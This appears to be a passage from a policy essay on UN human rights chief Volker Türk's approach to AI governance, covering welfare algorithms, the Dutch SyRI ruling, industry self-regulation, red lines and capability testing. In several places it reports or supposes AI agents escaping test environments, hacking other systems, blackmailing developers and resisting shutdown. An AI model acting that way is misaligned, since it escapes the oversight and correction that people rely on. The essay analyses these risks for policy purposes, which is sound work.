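The claimant first needs to know that software was involved. OHCHR says authorities should tell people when they make decisions automatically or with automated help. It also wants public registers of the uses that matter most to human rights. If the agency's letter doesn't mention software, she or a claimants' group could check the register for the system's purpose, developer and operator. Otherwise she may assume that a caseworker made a mistake, and her complaint won't address the cause.

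Next, she needs reasons that she can answer. If the agency tells her that her income changed sharply in October, she can send in an employment contract, but she can't answer a notice that says only "the system assessed your risk as high". A published impact assessment would help if it showed that the software often misreads irregular incomes. If the supplier claims that its method is a trade secret, the agency could let an independent expert or a judge examine the software in confidence, which would address any genuine concern about competitors.

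She can then ask for human review, which CADE lists among OHCHR's recommendations along with a right to contest AI-assisted decisions. By Türk's standard, the reviewer needs enough time to read her contract and the power to restore her payments. An independent audit can show whether reviewers use that time and power. About 85% of the flags in the example are wrong, so reviewers who uphold nearly all of them are just approving the software's output.

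If the review fails, she can go to an independent regulator or a court. A court can overturn the decision in her case, while a regulator with enough power can investigate the whole system and order the agency to suspend it. Neither can expect her to test the software on large numbers of claimants. The audit gives her some of the evidence, and a rule on the burden of proof could help her more. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants to shift that burden to AI providers, according to GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). In 2022, the European Commission proposed a more modest directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

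Finally, she needs compensation. The agency would owe her the missed payments, and perhaps damages if she fell behind on her rent. It should also correct her record and tell any other authority that received it. The supplier may be in another country and its data broker in a third, where her court can't easily obtain documents or enforce a judgment. She can avoid much of this by suing the agency, because a state remains responsible for public services it contracts out, but someone whose only claim is against a foreign company can't do this.

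### The SyRI judgment

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Civil liberties groups and a trade union had sued the state over it. SyRI let central and local authorities combine previously separate data, including records on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. It compared the data with a risk model and produced reports on people who might be worth investigating. According to OHCHR, it targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods.

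The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But they found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because it did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The government had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour to it, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, and stopped using SyRI.

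The SyRI case shows that human rights law can stop an AI system. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and the government's secrecy counted against it. Secrecy would count against a government in much the same way under OHCHR's recommendation not to use systems that nobody can properly audit.

The ruling was narrower than a ban on welfare risk scoring, because parliament could still pass a law with better safeguards. The court noted a risk of bias but did not find that SyRI discriminated, although OHCHR later described its effect as "de facto discrimination". The court ruled more than five years after the legislation took effect and awarded no compensation.

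The result depended on Dutch law as well. Dutch courts can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty, while a British court can only declare an act of parliament incompatible with the Convention and leave parliament to decide what to do. The UN covenant on civil and political rights also protects privacy, but it has no court of its own to issue binding judgments. Even in the Netherlands, the ruling covered only SyRI, not the tax authority's separate risk scoring of childcare benefit claims. That scoring was part of a scandal over thousands of wrongly accused families, which led the government to resign in January 2021.

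## How his approach compares with industry-led and safety-focused regulation

The claimants in the SyRI case could point to a particular system and to the law that authorised it. People who worry about frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, usually can't, because companies train these models before customers work out most of the uses. Companies and safety researchers have developed their own ways of controlling these models, and Türk accepts them in part.

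Under industry-led regulation, AI companies write their own safety rules, decide whether they have followed them and can change them. Safety-focused regulation means testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for signs that people could lose control of them. Companies can run these tests voluntarily, or the law can require them. For example, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the most serious risks and report serious incidents.

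| | Human rights law, as Türk applies it | Industry-led | Safety-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm counts? | Any unjustified interference with a right, from a wrongly stopped benefit to a death | Whatever the company's policy covers | Mainly large-scale harm from dangerous capabilities or loss of control |
| Who judges it? | Regulators and courts, after hearing the people affected | The company | Technical testers, who may work for the company, a government or an independent body |
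| What is the evidence? | Impact assessments, error rates by group, complaints and testimony | Internal tests and reviews | Capability tests, attempts to defeat safeguards, incident reports |
| What is binding? | Treaties bind states, and national law binds companies | Nothing, unless a law or contract repeats the promise | Only the tests that a law requires |
| What can an injured person do? | Seek review, a court order or compensation, where national law allows | Complain to the company, or sue under ordinary law | Usually sue under ordinary law, since safety rules rarely include compensation |

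A welfare agency can use a model to falsely accuse 49,500 people even if testers found none of the dangerous capabilities on their list. But an assessor studying the agency's software would probably not discover that the underlying model could help someone shut down a power station.

### The companies' case for regulating themselves

AI companies know more about their models than anyone else. They have the training records, the computers needed for large tests and many of the people who know how to design those tests. A government inspector would depend on the companies' cooperation and would probably have to recruit from their staff.

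Companies can also act faster than parliaments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the software at the leading AI companies. By contrast, the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses will not apply until more than six years after the European Commission proposed them.

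Companies have also adopted safeguards voluntarily. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in 2023 and revised it in 2025. Under the 2025 version, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches a high level in any of these areas, OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision.

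A company that holds back a product until its safeguards are ready gives up sales, which counts against the view that voluntary safeguards are only public relations. But under this framework OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate, and it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. A member of the public would have little means of stopping OpenAI from doing so.

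### Türk's open letter

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) described as a call to slow down. Amodei wanted companies to keep developing AI but take the time needed for safeguards against AI agents going rogue. He also called for outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

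Two days later, Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers. He welcomed Amodei's proposal, and industry self-regulation in general, but called voluntary measures "nowhere near sufficient" to deal with existing harms or to stop advanced models from getting around human safeguards. He asked the states that host frontier companies to verify what the companies' models can do, and to make the companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence.

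If a model escaped its test environment, a reporting rule would require the company to tell a regulator, even if it preferred not to. Verification would let someone outside the company check its account of what the model could do. Due diligence would cover questions that a containment test doesn't, such as whose private data the developer used and whose work the model might replace.

Türk wrote that the host states have a "particular obligation" to hold these companies to account. That obligation is easier to defend for frontier AI than for most exports. A state's duty to protect people generally covers only those within its borders, but a model that escaped human control in California would endanger Californians too, so the United States' duty already applies. In its 2018 general comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee went further and said that states must take measures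 to address activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere.

A general comment on the covenant on civil and political rights is an authoritative interpretation but is not binding. China, whose companies Türk placed at the forefront of AI alongside American ones, has not ratified the covenant. Türk urged China and the United States to align their approaches so that competition would not encourage "a race to the bottom".

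### From present harms to existential risk

In February 2023 Türk called recent advances in AI a grave threat to human rights, as Dawn's *AI poses ‘serious risk’ for human rights, says UN* (2023) reported. For the next three years he talked mostly about harms that existing systems were already causing or might soon cause. In *Our rights are a blueprint to help manage rapidly evolving technologies*, Türk (2025) listed privacy and the job market among the risks. In November 2025 he called the threats to privacy, political participation, free expression and work "clear and present" and compared AI without proper safeguards to Frankenstein's monster, according to NDTV's *Generative AI Can Become Modern-Day Frankenstein's Monster, Warns UN Rights Chief*. In February 2026 he was still stressing inequity, bias and discrimination in an interview with UN News (2026).

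Türk (2026) went much further in *HRC63*, his address to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. He warned that advanced AI could be "an existential risk to humanity", a fear he said he shared with industry insiders. He called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security, independent verification, and agreed red lines, meaning things AI may never do or be used for.

Türk alluded to AI agents escaping from test environments and breaking into other organisations' systems, which companies had disclosed, and to models resorting to blackmail, which researchers had documented in published tests. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the transcript of the speech contains no company names, and Gizmodo also noted that he named none.

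TRT Haber's *Dev yapay zeka şirketlerinin çalışanları* reports that in July, more than 1,000 senior employees and researchers at AI and technology companies asked the US government for a slowdown. A month earlier, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

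Türk did not explain how AI might end humanity. A spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. People could recover from such disasters. In his letter a week later, he wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives". Safety researchers usually use the term more narrowly, to mean extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

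His standard for judging AI stayed the same. In the September address, he also asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. In the letter, he wrote that AI's risks and governance should be judged mainly by AI's impact on human rights, and that safety includes protecting communities, institutions and future generations. By that standard, a perfectly contained model could still be unsafe if border guards used it to turn away refugees unlawfully.

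Some safety researchers agree with him. A declaration from The Elders, a group of former leaders, calls for AI safety to cover "social, political, and economic impact". Its signatories include Mary Robinson, who once held Türk's job, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety.

### Red lines and how to check them

The EU's AI Act already contains red lines, but The Next Web points out that they ban uses of AI, not capabilities. In his address, Türk called AI that escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers "too powerful", which suggests a limit on the model itself. Such a limit may be harder to follow. Police, for example, can comply with a ban on a use by switching the system off, but a developer may not find out that a model has crossed a capability limit until after training it.

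Suppose governments agree that no model may be capable of escaping a sealed test environment. Independent testers let a new model try 1,000 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no escapes would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If customers then ran the model a million times in similar conditions, the test result would still be compatible with nearly 3,000 escapes. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

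Tests alone therefore can't guarantee safety. Developers also need barriers that still work when a model misbehaves, such as a block on internet access, and outsiders need to be able to inspect those barriers.

The Next Web describes independent verification as the demand the industry has resisted most consistently. Amodei's call for outside evaluation is a step towards it, but a company that chooses and pays its evaluator still has a lot of influence over the result. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *Super Intelligence*, made a similar criticism of a White House AI accord, comparing it to a match in which the players choose the referee.

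Many people who want capability limits also want governments to enforce them. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, calling for binding limits by the end of 2026 and an independent body to enforce them. No such agreement existed when Türk spoke. Habertürk's *Bilim insanlarından yapay zekâ için uluslararası denetim çağrısı* (2026) reports that about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called in October 2026 for an international body to oversee advanced AI capable of cyberattacks. They also called for common safety standards and records of major incidents. Türk agrees that rules should be binding, but he disagrees with a purely safety-focused approach about which harms they should cover.

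### No remedy after an extinction

There is a serious case that human rights law is the wrong tool for this kind of risk. An impact assessment covers specific people in a specific setting, whereas testers can find out whether a model can attack a power grid before anyone has decided how to use it. Human rights law also relies heavily on remedies. The seasonal worker in the welfare example can get her payments back, but after human extinction there would be no claimant, no court and no government to pay compensation. Courts also often improve the law by ruling on past mistakes, which would be impossible after extinction.

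According to the Human Rights Committee's general comment, the right to life requires states to prevent reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. A government that let a company train a dangerous model without adequate checks could therefore be in breach before anyone died. It could meet its duty under human rights law partly by requiring capability tests, which safety researchers would design.

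Türk's approach deals with the problem of remedies better than the problem of expertise. A regulator can't work out from the right to life which capabilities to test for, or what result should stop a training run. A court would also struggle to decide whether an unprecedented disaster is reasonably foreseeable when specialists disagree about it so widely. One Anthropic employee put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Several members of the UN's scientific panel have warned against apocalyptic rhetoric, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reported. One of them, Google DeepMind executive Joelle Barral, said "investing in fear is not that helpful".

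### Who decides what chances to take

Türk gave another reply at the RightsX summit in Geneva on 19 November 2026. When people discuss the chances that AI will cause civilisation to collapse, he said, "we need to ask: who decides what chances we take?" (Kitson, 2026, *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*).

Testers can help estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. If experts put the chance that a new model kills everyone at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be about 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. The company's directors might go ahead anyway, without giving nearly everyone else at risk a say, because the model could help cure diseases and they expect a rival to build it if they don't.

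Türk's argument about concentrated power matters most here. At RightsX he said that five technology companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, and called the way the technology is governed "almost mediaeval". He thinks ordinary people's rights are the first to suffer when power is concentrated like this. In his September letter he complained that the world depends almost entirely on a few companies to make the right choices for everyone. Better tests would not change that dependence if the same companies decided what to do with the results.

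Governments can misuse power too. If Washington and Beijing controlled the testing and licensing of frontier models, they would be deciding for everyone else, and either might use its access for surveillance. Human rights law at least limits what a government may do with such powers, which a technical standard for model testing does not. Türk wants to work through international forums so that two governments don't decide for the rest, but none of the UN bodies he addresses can compel either of them.

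### The Universal Declaration as a task for AI

At RightsX, Türk also discussed how companies train models and suggested giving the Universal Declaration "as the task to AI". Anthropic has tried something similar with its AI model, Claude. Its 2023 list of principles for Claude drew partly on the Declaration, and in training the model revised its own answers to fit those principles. The idea is appealing because the Declaration already has wide support and no AI company wrote it.

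But rights in the Declaration can conflict. Suppose a journalist asks a model to help with an article about a government minister's secret illness. Article 19 protects the journalist's freedom of expression, and Article 12 protects the minister's privacy. Article 29 allows the law to limit one person's rights to protect another's, but doesn't settle which should prevail here. A court would ask whether the illness affects the minister's work, hear both sides and give reasons for its decision, which the loser could appeal. The model would answer in seconds with only the journalist's side of the case.

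Respecting rights also differs from being tasked with securing them. A model that respects rights would refuse to help a torturer, but a model tasked with protecting everyone's right to life might read private messages to look for murderers, or resist a shutdown while lives were at stake. In September, Türk warned about models resisting shutdown. Developers would still need human oversight, and safety tests to find out what the model had learned from its training.

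### Responses from governments and companies

Some governments already shared much of Türk's view. At the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said that AI could lead either to digital rights or to oligarchy. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, described a proposed Canadian law that would keep chatbots away from children until someone had proved them safe. Morocco's representative was more doubtful and, according to the UN transcript, said that existing rights seem insufficient because it is hard to measure how an algorithm manipulates a child's psychology.

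The Trump administration is the government Türk most needs to persuade, but it has largely stopped listening. It disengaged from the Human Rights Council in 2025, accusing the council of anti-Israeli bias, according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*.

Companies have been more receptive, at least on safety. On 23 September, nine days after the letter, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged UN member states to cooperate on safety standards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). A company could support such standards and still oppose mandatory human rights due diligence, which would also cover discrimination, privacy and working conditions.

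The most common objection is still that regulation slows innovation. In the letter, Türk answered that nobody should have to give up their rights in exchange for "claims of technological progress". At RightsX, he called the need for some regulation "a no-brainer", since even a bottle of milk must go through layers of testing and rules before it reaches a shop.

Türk is right that safety rules are normal, but his statement in July that regulation and innovation are "not a trade-off" is too strong. Amodei himself proposes slowing down so that safeguards can catch up. Delaying a useful medical tool can also lead to deaths. The better defence is that some delays are worth accepting, particularly when a mistake could be irreversible. A country that accepts those delays alone may fall behind a less careful rival, so this defence works best if the United States and China adopt similar rules.
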